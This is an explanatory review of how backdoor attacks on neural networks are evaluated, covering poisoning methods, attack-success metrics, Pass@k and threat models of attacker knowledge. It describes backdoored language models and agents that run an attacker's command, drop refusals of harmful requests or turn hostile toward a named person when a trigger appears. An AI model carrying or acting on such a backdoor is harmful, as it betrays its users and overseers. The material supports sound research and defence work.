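# Evaluating backdoor attacks on neural networks: attacker knowledge, defences and what the results show

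## What is a backdoor attack, and how is its success measured?

A backdoor attack makes a machine-learning model do what the attacker wants when a chosen signal, called the trigger, appears in its input. Otherwise, the model works normally. The trigger could be a sticker on a road sign or a phrase in a question to a chatbot. The behaviour it causes is called the target behaviour, and may be a wrong label, an answer the model should have refused to give or, if the model operates a computer, a malicious command. Research on backdoor attacks on neural networks dates from 2017. Most of the early work was on image classifiers, but much of the newer work is on language models and agents, which are language models that run commands and use other software.

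A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's output on examples with the correct answers and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The network learns to recognise a stop sign from whatever regularities in the examples help to get the answers right, not from a rule that someone wrote. The attacker exploits this. If enough training images pair a yellow sticker with the answer "speed limit", responding to yellow stickers also reduces the error.

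Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, supplied the standard example. Their network located traffic signs in photographs taken from a car and sorted them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They trained it on a set that included stop signs with a small picture pasted on and the label "speed limit". With a yellow square as the trigger, the finished network took 90.3% of the marked stop signs for speed-limit signs; with a picture of a bomb or a flower, about 94%. On unmarked signs the yellow-square network was right 89.3% of the time, against 90.0% for an honestly trained one. Gu and colleagues then stuck a Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. (They took the note off afterwards.)

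A customer who bought this network and tested it on a private set of photographs would have had little reason to complain, because none of those photographs would have contained the trigger. The network behaves like two networks combined, one that classifies signs and another that detects the sticker and then overrules the first. The customer usually specifies the architecture, so the attacker cannot add a separate network and must train one set of weights to do both jobs. Inside the backdoored sign network, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was in the picture.

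Stickers can also fool a network that nobody has tampered with. Inputs crafted to do this are called adversarial examples, which Gu and colleagues describe as "bugs in non-malicious models". NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on a finished model as evasion and attacks during training as poisoning. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the two by what the attacker controls. The adversarial attacker controls the input but not the training, and so must search for a pattern that exploits an existing weakness. The backdoor attacker has no control over the model once it is in use, but can interfere with training, and so picks a convenient pattern in advance and creates the weakness to match. The two are easily confused in measurements, because a sticker that would have fooled an untampered network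 anyway will also look like a successful trigger.

### Ways in

An attacker can plant a backdoor in the data, code or weights, according to *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences. Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples. For instance, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker can only get documents into the web text that a developer uses to train a language model, and that the developer is honest.

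An attacker with access to the training process or its code can do more, such as changing the quantity that training minimises. This was the original concern in *BadNets*, where a customer outsources training to a malicious company. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, call this full control, and anything less partial control. Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model, and those with more control don't necessarily know more.

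The remaining way to plant a backdoor is through a model's finished weights. An attacker can edit them directly or publish a backdoored model for others to download and adapt. Gu and colleagues tested the second case by retraining the last layers of a backdoored US sign network on clean photographs of Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The backdoor weakened but survived. The adapted network classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs correctly, but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. A network without a backdoor, retrained in the same way, scored 72.7% and 70.2%.

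### Labels and triggers

In dirty-label poisoning the attacker changes the labels of the poisoned examples, as with the stop signs marked "speed limit", while in clean-label poisoning the labels stay correct. Clean-label poisoning can still work, because if a sticker keeps turning up on speed-limit signs, the network may come to treat the sticker as evidence of a speed-limit sign. NIST regards clean-label poisoning as the more realistic threat, though it typically takes more poisoned examples. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a shared collection but antivirus tools decide its label. The distinction fits language models less well. When a developer trains a chatbot on questions paired with answers, the answer serves as the label, but raw web text has no labels.

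A trigger can be the same pattern in every input, or it can change with the input so that poisoned examples need not share a visible mark. *Backdoor Attacks with Input-unique Triggers in NLP* (2023) describes an input-dependent method for text classifiers. Its altered sentences scored 0.79 to 0.87 for similarity to the originals, compared with 0.65 to 0.73 for two earlier methods. Its success rates were comparable to those of the baseline attacks, and in some cases slightly lower. The most effective baseline inserted fixed rare words, which are easy for the classifier to learn but also easy for a reader to spot.

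A trigger can be a topic or ordinary text instead of a special mark. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built roughly 800 backdoored language models to test defences. Some of these models turned negative whenever the conversation concerned one named person. Hu and colleagues used a family of ordinary file paths as triggers, any of which might appear in a user's own request.

### The basic measures

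The poison rate is the poisoned share of the training set. In the formula of Guo and colleagues,

poison rate = P / (P + B),

where P is the number of poisoned examples, the poison count, and B the number of benign ones. Not everyone divides by the same total. Gu and colleagues added poisoned copies equal to some fraction of the original set, so a fraction of 10% in their notation is 10 in 110, or 9.1%, by this formula. For an attacker who poisons a single class, the share within that class matters as well: 100 poisoned images in a training set of 10,000 make a rate of 1%, but they may be 10% of the class they sit in.

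With language models, the same number of poisoned documents can correspond to very different poisoning rates. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted 250 documents, or about 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), in the training text of models of different sizes. These documents made up 0.0035% of the text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a difference of about twenty-two times. A study that varies only the count or only the rate therefore needs to state which one it varies.

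Clean accuracy is the ordinary test score:

clean accuracy = correct outputs on trigger-free inputs / trigger-free inputs tested.

A backdoored model's accuracy on clean inputs is meaningful only when compared with that of a model without a backdoor trained in the same way, and an average can hide damage. In *BadNets*, the network with the bomb trigger lost about three percentage points of accuracy overall, but its accuracy on unmarked speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a careful customer might have noticed.

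The attack success rate, or ASR, is

ASR = triggered inputs that produce the target behaviour / triggered inputs tested.

Guo and colleagues leave images of the target class out of this test. If the attacker's target is "speed limit", any competent network will usually give that label to a speed-limit sign with a sticker on it, even without a backdoor, so counting the image would overstate the attack's success.

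Success is easy to define for a classifier, but for a language model researchers have to choose a definition. Hu and colleagues searched the output for the attacker's command, then had another model check a sample of the matches. It judged 98.5% of them executable for the file-path trigger and 93.7% for a rare-string trigger. Hughes and colleagues counted negative remarks about the named person only among answers that discussed that person, which changes the denominator. Souly and colleagues, whose main backdoor made models produce gibberish, did not count successful outputs for that backdoor. They measured how much less predictable the text became after the trigger, known as its increase in perplexity, and considered the attack successful if the increase exceeded 50. These are all reasonable choices, but an ASR of 90% under one definition is not equivalent to 90% under another.

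### What ASR leaves out

Suppose a trainer builds a sign classifier from 10,000 images, 100 of them poisoned. A tester trains a second network the same way, but on clean images, and runs four tests on both. The counts in this example are invented.

| Test inputs | Outcome counted | Honest model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ordinary signs, no sticker | correct label | 950 | 945 |
| 200 stop signs with the trigger sticker | "speed limit" | 12 | 184 |
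| 200 stop signs with no sticker | "speed limit" | 2 | 4 |
| 200 stop signs with a similar sticker | "speed limit" | 10 | 70 |

The poison rate is 1%. Clean accuracy is 94.5%, compared with 95.0% for the honest network, and ASR is 184/200, or 92%. If the tester had also included 100 speed-limit signs with stickers, and both networks had read them all correctly, ASR would have risen to 284/300, or 95%, and the honest network's ASR would have been 37%.

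The honestly trained network also misclassifies 12 of the 200 stop signs that carry the trigger, perhaps because the sticker covers some of the lettering. That is 6%, so poisoning accounts for 86 of the 92 percentage points in the ASR. If the honestly trained network had misclassified 170 of them, the ASR would still be 92%, but poisoning would account for only seven points.

Published attacks have resembled the second case. Shen and colleagues re-examined an attack on text classifiers in which the attacker triggers the backdoor by rewriting a sentence in a particular style, such as poetry. Poisoned classifiers gave the attacker's label to roughly 90 to 98% of the rewritten sentences, but classifiers trained on clean data also gave it to 79 to 91% of them. On a hate-speech dataset, poisoning added less than five percentage points in every configuration. The clean classifiers' rates were high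 partly because the rewritten sentences were strange, and classifiers make mistakes on strange text, and partly because rewriting sometimes changed a sentence's meaning so that the attacker's label was correct. An attack that used inserted words instead had rates of 8 to 9% on clean models and 100% on poisoned ones.

Shen and colleagues therefore propose reporting the difference between the two rates. This is a clear improvement on ASR alone, but a small difference may reflect a poor test as much as a weak backdoor. If a clean model already gives the target label 90% of the time, for example, a backdoor can add at most ten percentage points, so it is better to report both rates.

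The results in *BadNets* show a real backdoor, although the paper only partly reports how an honest network responds to the trigger. In an experiment where the trigger was meant to cause any wrong label, the yellow square cut the honest network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, and the poisoned network's from 86.4% to 1.3%. For the well-known stop-sign result, Gu and colleagues don't report how often the honest network mistook stop signs bearing the yellow square for speed-limit signs. But it still recognised 81.3% of them correctly, so it made that mistake on at most 18.7%.

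Evaluators also need to test the poisoned model without the trigger. In the table, it gives the target label to 4 of 200 unmarked stop signs, a false-trigger rate of 2%. Hughes and colleagues report this rate for models with a backdoor meant to switch off refusals of harmful requests. Their strongest such backdoor in a model with 12 billion weights had an ASR of 79%, but the same model complied with 45% of harmful requests when the trigger was absent. In a model with 70 billion weights, the figures were 40% and 0%. The smaller model's backdoor therefore has a much higher ASR, but its trigger adds slightly less, at 34 percentage points against 40. It is also poorly hidden, since an ordinary safety test of the smaller model would show that something was wrong.

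A backdoor can also respond to inputs that resemble the trigger. The poisoned network in the table classifies 70 of 200 stop signs with a similar sticker (35%) as speed-limit signs, against 5% for the unpoisoned network. With 200 images, each rate has a sampling error of a few percentage points. Souly and colleagues report near-trigger accuracy, the share of near-trigger inputs on which the model does *not* show the target behaviour, which would be 65% here. They also use "clean accuracy" for the share of trigger-free outputs without the target behaviour. This is the complement of the false-trigger rate and doesn't measure how well the model does its ordinary task.

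Leakage to similar inputs can be severe. When Hughes and colleagues tied a backdoor to one US president, the names of two other presidents activated it up to 97% of the time. In another of their models, a safety classifier, 97% of randomly chosen vocabulary items flipped the label. The planted trigger ranked first among the candidates there, but the ranking was worthless. A high success rate for a string shows that the behaviour is easy to bring out. To tell whether anyone planted that particular string, a tester needs to compare its success rate with those of other strings.

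How much leakage counts as failure depends on what the attacker wanted. Hu and colleagues wanted their backdoor to respond to file paths that never appeared in the poisoned documents, so they would count those responses as successes. After the first stage of later training, it responded to such paths 92.0% of the time, compared with 92.2% for paths that had appeared. A near-trigger test must therefore first define which inputs belong to the trigger and which only resemble it.

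### One try or many

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce the target behaviour on one try and not on the next. Pass@1 is the average success rate per try. Pass@k is the share of prompts on which at least one of k tries succeeds. If every try had the same chance p, independently of the others, then

Pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a backdoor works on 8% of tries (p = 8%) and k = 32, the chance that all 32 tries fail is 0.92^32, or about 7%. Pass@32 is therefore about 93%.

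Hu and colleagues report a headline Pass@32 of 92.7% for their largest model with the file-path trigger. That figure alone is consistent with a backdoor that works on 8% of tries or on nearly all of them. Pass@1 was 50.9%. Independent tries at that rate would have given a Pass@32 of practically 100%. The actual figure was lower because some prompts hardly ever set off the backdoor, however often they were repeated.

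This is clearer with their rare-string trigger. One training run had a Pass@1 of 3.96%. The formula predicts a Pass@32 of about 73%, but the measured value was 20.0%. All the successes came from a fifth of the prompts, where the backdoor worked about one time in five.

Hu and colleagues defend Pass@32 by arguing that a deployed agent encounters the trigger "over many turns and users" and the attacker needs only one success. That is fair, but it does not quite justify Pass@32, which repeats the *same* prompt 32 times, because many users would send many different prompts. If 32 users each sent one request, drawn at random from prompts like those in the test, the attacker's chance of at least one success would be the 73% from the formula, well above the measured 20%. For a single user with a single request, it would be about 4%. Both chances can be calculated from Pass@1 and an estimate of how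 often the trigger will appear. Pass@32 is appropriate when the attacker can make the agent retry one fixed request.

The controls have to use the same number of tries as the attack. Hu and colleagues report Pass@32 figures for their attacks beside a false-trigger rate of at most 0.06% of samples. That rate reaches 1.0% when counted by prompt over 32 tries. The change is immaterial beside a success rate of 92.7%, and small but not negligible beside the rare-string trigger's average of 10.5%. Their clean models never produced the command on any prompt, with or without the trigger, so even the 10.5% result reflects a backdoor created by the poisoning.

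## How is an attacker's knowledge and capability described?

The attacker in *BadNets* trained the whole network, while the one in Hu and colleagues' study could only add documents to a developer's training text. The same attack success rate is much more surprising in the second case, so papers on backdoors usually include a threat model, a statement of what the attacker and the defender want, know and can do.

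An attacker's knowledge is what they can see, and their capability is what they can change or repeat. An attacker can have either without the other. A worker who labels photographs for a car company can corrupt its training data without knowing what kind of network the company trains. Anyone who downloads an open model can inspect every weight in it, but cannot change the copies that other people use.

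### What an attacker can know and do

An attacker may know some or all of the following:

- the training data, or at least what sort of data it is
- the architecture, meaning the layout of the network
- the weights
- the training procedure, including the learning algorithm and its settings
- the defence, if there is one

Attackers also differ in capability:

- how many training examples they can add or alter, and at what stage of training
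- whether they choose the labels of those examples
- whether they control the training itself, or can edit the weights
- whether they can get the trigger into the finished model's input
- how many trial runs they can make before the real attack

What counts as knowledge of the training data depends on how the model is trained. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, distinguishes training from scratch, handing all the training to an outside company, and fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller dataset. In the fine-tuning case, "the training data" means the fine-tuning set, so an attacker can know all of it and still know nothing about most of the data the model learned from. An attacker who poisons data before training cannot know the final weights, because they do not exist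 yet, and can at best predict them by training a model on the same data.

Someone must also present the trigger to the model. NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the test data, which is plainly right for a sticker on a road sign. The requirement is weaker for language models. If the trigger is a politician's name or an ordinary file path, users will supply it, though the attacker then can't control when the backdoor activates. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who controls a web page. One agent visits the page while a developer records its actions as training data for a second agent. If the second agent later visits the same page, it encounters the trigger there, so the same page both plants and activates the backdoor.

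An attacker may also be able to do trial runs, which means training a model on a candidate set of poisoned examples and measuring the ASR. This takes far more computation than the queries in NIST's list of capabilities, in which the attacker sends inputs to a finished model and reads the outputs. *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) treats the number of trial runs as a separate budget. An attacker choosing nine poisoned examples from 900 candidates has about 10²¹ possible sets, and a practical budget may cover only a few hundred runs. In the paper's experiments, ASR ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which examples were chosen, with the model, trigger and number of poisoned examples held fixed.

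An attacker needs some knowledge of how the victim trains to test an attack realistically. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, point out that many data-poisoning papers assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure and can therefore test the attack beforehand. A paper may describe its attacker as only adding data, yet still assume the attacker can test the attack as many times as the researchers did.

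### Published schemes

Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, write the attacker's knowledge as

θ = (D, X, M, w),

where D is the training data, X the set of features (the properties of each input that the model uses), M the learning algorithm together with the quantity it minimises, and w the trained weights. An attacker with perfect knowledge has all four. With limited knowledge, a hat marks each component that the attacker has to estimate:

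surrogate data: θ = (D̂, X, M, ŵ)

surrogate learner: θ = (D, X, M̂, ŵ)

In the surrogate-data case, the attacker knows the algorithm but not the data, and collects similar data instead. In the surrogate-learner case, the data may be public, but the attacker has to guess the algorithm. The weights have a hat in both cases because a wrong guess about either the data or the algorithm leads to different weights.

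Capability is not part of θ. It enters as a set Φ, which contains every version of the attack examples that the attacker is able to produce. The best attack is then

the option c in Φ for which A(c, θ) is largest,

where A is the attacker's estimate of how well an option would work. Muñoz-González and colleagues use this for attacks that make a model less accurate, but the notation suits backdoors equally well, and it gives a good reason to keep knowledge and capability apart. More capability means more options in Φ. More knowledge means a better estimate of what each option would achieve. An attacker with a large Φ and a poor θ can do many things and has little idea which of them will work.

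Few real attackers have perfect knowledge. Researchers study attackers who do mainly to find the worst case, which is informative only if the attacker uses that knowledge well. Muñoz-González and colleagues account for this by also classifying an attack as a surrogate-learner attack when the attacker knows the algorithm but cannot work out the best attack on it.

Liao, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Backdoor Embedding in Convolutional Neural Network Models via Invisible Perturbation*, use three levels for backdoors in image classifiers. With full knowledge, the attacker knows both the training data and the model. With partial knowledge, the attacker knows the data or the architecture, but not both. With minimal knowledge, the attacker knows neither, and has only a general idea of what the model does and what kind of data it learned from. "Partial" thus covers two quite different attackers,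 who roughly match the two limited cases of Muñoz-González and colleagues. (The paper's abbreviations for them swap meanings within a page.)

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report: When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, object to coarse levels such as white-box and black-box. Their example is a commercial malware detector with a publicly known architecture, private training data, and a mixture of known and secret features. Neither label would be much use for describing its attacker. They instead use four separate scales: knowledge of the features, of the algorithm and of the training examples, and "leverage", the set of features that the attacker can modify. They also include limits on resources, such as the number of poisoned examples. For each scale, they check whether earlier papers state the attacker's limits and whether those papers test them.

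The coarse labels "white-box", "grey-box" and "black-box" are still in use. Abad and colleagues, in their 2025 review of defences, use "white-box" for an attacker with full access to the architecture, weights, training process and data, such as one who plants a backdoor in their own model, using their own data, and then releases it. A black-box attacker has only indirect influence, such as by putting stickers on real stop signs in the hope that someone will photograph them for a training set. Everything else is grey-box, including an attacker who can poison part of the data but does not control the model or its training. These definitions put knowledge and control on a single scale, whereas NIST applies the same three terms to knowledge alone.

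### The same attacker under different labels

A hypothetical attacker knows the architecture, the training settings and the entire training set, and can add a few examples to that set. The attacker cannot otherwise interfere with training and does not know what defence the victim uses.

Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *The Eminence in Shadow*, would call this attacker white-box. Their white-box setting requires knowledge of the architecture and the data distribution, and they state that the attacker manipulates only data. Muhamed and colleagues also use "white-box" for attackers who can see a model's internals but cannot change the training algorithm. For Abad and colleagues, the same attacker is grey-box because someone else controls the training. The attacker is also grey-box under the definitions in *New data poison attacks on machine learning classifiers for mobile exfiltration* (2022),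 but because they do not know the defence. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) is looser and counts attackers as white-box if they know the data, features, algorithm and weights "at least partially".

The meaning of "black-box" also varies between papers. In *The Eminence in Shadow*, a black-box attacker has no direct knowledge of the victim's task, model or data. An earlier paper with the same lead author, *Poison in the Well* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), uses the term for an attacker who knows part of the training data, and calls one who knows neither the data nor the architecture "data-free". *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, would class an attacker who has part of the data as grey-box. Two papers that report successful black-box attacks may therefore have tested attackers with little in common, and the only way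 to tell is to check what each attacker knew or had access to.

### Four attackers compared

The table describes four attackers by what they typically have instead of by label. A particular attacker could have more or less.

| Attacker | Knows | Can change | Can rehearse on | Lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author of public web pages | what the developer has published | the text of their own pages | their own, usually smaller, models | any view of the data filters or the training |
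| Data contractor | the task, the required format, their own share of the data | the examples in that share, often with their labels | their own models | the rest of the data, the weights, the training settings |
| Publisher of model weights | everything about the model up to its release | data, training and weights up to its release | the real model, with a guess at its later fine-tuning | the user's fine-tuning data and settings, the final weights |
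| Insider at a laboratory | depending on the job: data, filters, code, weights, defences | depending on the job: any of these | possibly the laboratory's own systems | whatever the job gives no access to |

The web author needs no access to the company. *Secretly Loyal AIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues from judgement rather than measurement that this attacker would see so little of the training that they could probably plant only basic backdoors.

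The contractor works closer to the model but still needs fairly little knowledge. In Boisvert and colleagues' test, the contractor supplies recordings of an agent at work. The contractor has to know what the agent sees and which commands it accepts, because the agent would learn nothing useful from recordings with invalid commands, but doesn't need to know the weights or training settings. Dawson, Umer and Polikar (2022), in *Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks*, consider someone who contributes data to be the realistic attacker. In their view, an outsider could control the training only after "a catastrophic failure of operational security", and a company that sells training services would ruin its reputation by planting backdoors. Their argument is reasonable for outsourced training, but it is weaker for someone who uploads weights under a false name and doesn't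 apply to an employee.

An attacker who publishes pre-trained weights has complete control over them before release but can neither observe nor influence the victim's fine-tuning, which the backdoor has to survive. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) assumes that the attacker does not know the victim's fine-tuning settings. It considers one attacker who has the victim's whole fine-tuning dataset, as could happen if it is public, and another who has only data for a similar task from a different domain.

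Insiders are the hardest attackers to classify by knowledge. Liao and colleagues give an insider at a cloud company as an example of full knowledge, but they also say, when describing minimal knowledge, that even a malicious insider may be unable to access the data or the model. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors and hidden loyalties in AI systems, emphasises that insiders can study a company's data filters and may reach post-training, the later stages of shaping a model's behaviour. Known cases are few and poorly documented. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) mentions an intern who allegedly sabotaged a model's training by changing code. The allegation comes from a Chinese news report cited by Reuters. Still, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), even leading developers have acknowledged that they cannot yet defend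 against sophisticated insiders.

The table does not rank attackers from weakest to strongest. Attacker A counts as at least as strong as attacker B if A knows at least as much and can do at least as much on *every* dimension. This is a partial order, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. For example, an insider who can read and change all of a laboratory's data, code and weights is at least as strong as the web author, since insiders can put up web pages too.

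The contractor and the publisher, however, cannot be ranked. Suppose a company downloads a model and fine-tunes it on bought data. The publisher chose all the starting weights but has no influence on the fine-tuning, where the contractor's only control is over some of the examples. Similarly, an insider who maintains the data filters may know far more about the company's defences than the publisher does, but be unable to change any weights. Liao and colleagues' levels have the same structure, with full knowledge at the top, minimal knowledge at the bottom, and two kinds of partial knowledge in between that cannot be ranked against each other.

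One could rank attackers by giving points for each dimension and adding them up, but the ranking would depend on how many points each dimension received. For example, one would have to decide whether seeing a model's weights is worth more than having 300 trial runs. Muhamed and colleagues found that a method using only the measured success of its trial runs beat other methods, most of which needed to see inside the model. Someone who had given more points for seeing the weights would have predicted the opposite.

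### Surrogate models

Attackers can often make up for missing knowledge with a surrogate model, a stand-in for the victim's model that they train themselves or download. They develop the attack on the surrogate and hope it transfers, meaning it also works on the victim's model. Transfer is plausible because networks that learn similar tasks from similar data often rely on similar patterns. According to Cinà and colleagues, most black-box poisoning attacks published by 2022 worked this way. They add that such attacks are not really black-box, since building a good surrogate requires partial knowledge of the data or the model.

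Suciu and colleagues explain how a surrogate model can mislead an attacker. If the attacker guesses the wrong algorithm, the surrogate will respond differently to the poisoned examples than the victim's model does. If the attacker has too little data, the surrogate will have gaps that the victim's model does not have, and an attack that exploits those gaps will look stronger on the surrogate than it is against the victim. They also criticise earlier tests of transfer for usually hiding only one thing from the attacker, typically the algorithm, when security companies more often keep their features secret.

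Surrogates make the levels of knowledge less distinct than they appear. Liao and colleagues assume that a sophisticated attacker with minimal knowledge will gather data resembling the victim's, or adapt an open-source network to the same task. The more similar material is public, the closer this attacker comes to having partial knowledge. Even the white-box attacker in *The Eminence in Shadow* uses a surrogate, with the victim's architecture but a much smaller dataset. A surrogate cannot replace capability, because an attacker who has predicted the victim's model perfectly still needs a way to get examples into its training set.

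Even when a paper claims that its attacker knew nothing, the surrogate data may closely resemble the victim's. In the data-free test in *Poison in the Well*, the attacker prepared the trigger with images from CIFAR-100, a standard research dataset, and one of the targets was a classifier for CIFAR-10. The two datasets contain different classes of object, but both consist of tiny colour photographs selected from the same larger collection, so the attacker had images similar to the victim's training images without having any of them.

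## If a weak attacker succeeds, are stronger attackers a larger threat?

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, planted backdoors in face-recognition systems while acting as an attacker who knew nothing about the model or its training data. They added about 50 poisoned images to a training set of roughly 600,000, and the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time. If an attacker this weak can succeed, there is a sound argument that one who can read the weights or rewrite the training code is more dangerous. However, the argument depends on conditions that real attackers often don't meet, and it doesn't show how much more dangerous the stronger attacker is.

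### The floor argument

Suppose two attackers have the same goal, such as making a company's face-recognition system take anyone in a certain pair of glasses for the chief executive. They face the same system and the same defence. A strategy is a complete plan for the attack, including how to respond to anything the attacker learns along the way. Let W be the set of strategies open to the weak attacker, S the set open to the strong one, and V(a) the average success rate of strategy a. (It has to be an average because training is partly random.) Each attacker's best possible result is then

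B(weak) = the largest V(a) for any a in W

B(strong) = the largest V(a) for any a in S.

If every strategy in W is also in S, it follows that

B(strong) ≥ B(weak),

because the strong attacker can always do what the weak one would have done. This works for extra knowledge as well as extra control, since an attacker who has seen the weights can ignore them. Chen and colleagues' own example is an insider on the team that collects the training data, who could carry out their attack without using any inside knowledge of the model.

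Suppose researchers test one weak attack and it succeeds 70% of the time. The weak attacker's best success rate is then at least 70%, and so is the strong attacker's. The strong attacker's best rate could be anywhere from 70%, if the extra knowledge and control don't help with this goal, to 100%.

When a weak attacker already succeeds almost every time, a stronger one can do only slightly better. In *FlowMur*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked speech-recognition models using only recordings from the target class, and succeeded more than 95% of the time in most cases. A better-informed attacker could have added at most five percentage points in those cases. When they played the sounds through the air to a microphone a metre away, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time in quiet surroundings and more than 60% in noisy ones. A stronger attacker could therefore have gained much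 more in this more realistic test, up to 20 points in quiet surroundings and 40 in noisy ones.

A stronger attacker might also gain something that ASR does not measure, such as needing fewer poisoned examples or planting a backdoor that survives later training. If the goal is 90% success with no more than ten poisoned images, two attackers who both reach 95% with 50 images may have very different success rates with ten. Comparing attackers' best results therefore requires a goal that includes everything the attacker cares about.

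### When the strong attacker lacks the weak attacker's options

The argument fails if W contains a strategy that S does not. For example, someone who can corrupt part of a customer's training data can try an attack that only makes the model less accurate. Cinà and colleagues point out that an outside company hired to train the whole model cannot do this, although it has far more control, because the customer would test the model and reject it as inaccurate.

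Many pairs of attackers, such as the data contractor and the publisher of model weights, can't be ranked by strength. *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024) gives a precise rule for attacks on trained image classifiers, ranking one piece of information above another if an attacker could compute the second from the first. For example, a model's scores for every label rank above the top label alone, because an attacker can work out the top label from the scores but not the scores from the top label. Knowing a model's architecture and being able to query the model can't be ranked this way, because neither can substitute for the other. Success by an attacker with one therefore doesn't show that an attacker with the other would do at least as well.

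The same is true of resources. An insider who can do fewer trial runs than an outsider cannot use some of the outsider's strategies, no matter how much the insider knows.

### When the measured attack is not the best one

B(weak) and B(strong) are the best results each attacker could possibly achieve. Reaching them would take what *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls an "infinitely thorough" adversary, who spends as long as it takes to find the optimal attack. An experiment measures only the attacks that researchers thought of and had time to run, which can fall far short of the best possible result. In Muhamed and colleagues' experiments, the choice of poisoned examples alone moved success between 3% and 80%.

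If a weak attack succeeds 70% of the time, 70% remains a valid lower bound even if a better weak attack exists. But subtracting one attacker's result from another's doesn't reliably measure the gap between them, because both results are only lower bounds. Suppose the best known weak attack succeeds 70% of the time and the best known strong attack 85%. The strong attacker's extra access may add more or less than 15 points. If an untried weak attack would reach 90%, and 90% is also the most the strong attacker can achieve, the extra access adds nothing. If the weak attacker is already at their limit and the strong one could reach 100%, it adds 30 points.

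In published results, attacks that use more information can succeed less often. Fenaux and Kerschbaum compared recent attacks on undefended classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Three attacks that worked through surrogate models had average success rates of 72%, 80% and 93%, while a fourth, which by their account used more information, managed 19%. An attack that used only the model's predicted labels succeeded 99% of the time. Of four attacks that used the model's weights, three had success rates of 96 to 98% and one reached 100%.

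These figures do not show that information is useless or harmful to an attacker. They come from different papers, which tested different models and allowed different amounts of change to the images, and the 19% is for a single architecture. The floor argument requires attacks on the same model under the same rules, so it does not apply to this comparison. Even in a fair comparison, a poor result from a well-informed attack would only show that this attack used its information poorly.

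### When the defender treats attackers differently

Experiments usually keep the defence fixed, but a company may scan the models it downloads, buy data without checking it, and have a second employee review every change to its training code. A contractor who supplies data would then face different defences from an insider. Suppose the same poisoned examples would succeed 70% of the time if they came from the contractor, but only 20% of the time if the insider added them, because a reviewer would usually notice. The insider would be less likely to succeed, despite knowing more and being able to change more.

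The insider could get around this by posing as an outsider, for instance by submitting the examples through the contractor. If that works, the insider can use the weak attacker's strategy, and the weak attacker's success is again a lower bound on the insider's. If it doesn't, being an insider is a disadvantage for this attack. It is a familiar result in game theory that having more options may leave a player worse off when the opponent can prepare for them.

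Chen and colleagues give a related reason to take weak attackers seriously. They suggest that attacks which rely on access to the model require more resources, and may be easier to defend against because they may not carry over to a different model or survive retraining. That may well be true of those attacks, but an insider with access to the model could poison the data instead. Their point would count against the floor argument only if the access itself made an attacker easier to stop, as it does when a company watches its own staff more closely than its suppliers.

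### Two meanings of "threat"

So far a larger threat has meant a higher chance of success, given that someone tries. People who have to decide where to spend money on security usually mean something else, the total harm to expect from a group of attackers. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate risk as the frequency of attacks multiplied by the probability of success and the resulting harm. In a companion report on cyberattacks, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, split the frequency in two, which gives

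expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success.

A stronger attacker can be more likely to succeed and still belong to a group that does less damage, as in this invented example.

| | Weak group | Strong group |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 2 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 2 | 1 |
| Probability of success | 70% | 95% |
| Damage per success | $20,000 | $1,000,000 |
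| Expected successes per year | 140 | 1.9 |
| Expected annual damage | $2.8 million | $1.9 million |

An attempt by a strong attacker does $950,000 of damage on average, compared with $14,000 for a weak one. The weak group still poses more total risk because it makes a hundred times as many attempts. The strong group would pose more if each of its successes did more than about $1.47 million of damage.

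The floor argument applies only to the third row, the probability of success. If weak attackers succeed 70% of the time, strong ones can succeed at most 1/0.7, or about 1.4, times as often. The other rows have no such limit, and in the table the number of attackers and the damage per success each differ by a factor of 50. A backdoor experiment in which a weak attacker is very successful therefore shows that the important difference between attackers is not their probability of success. Their ranking by total risk will depend on quantities the experiment did not measure.

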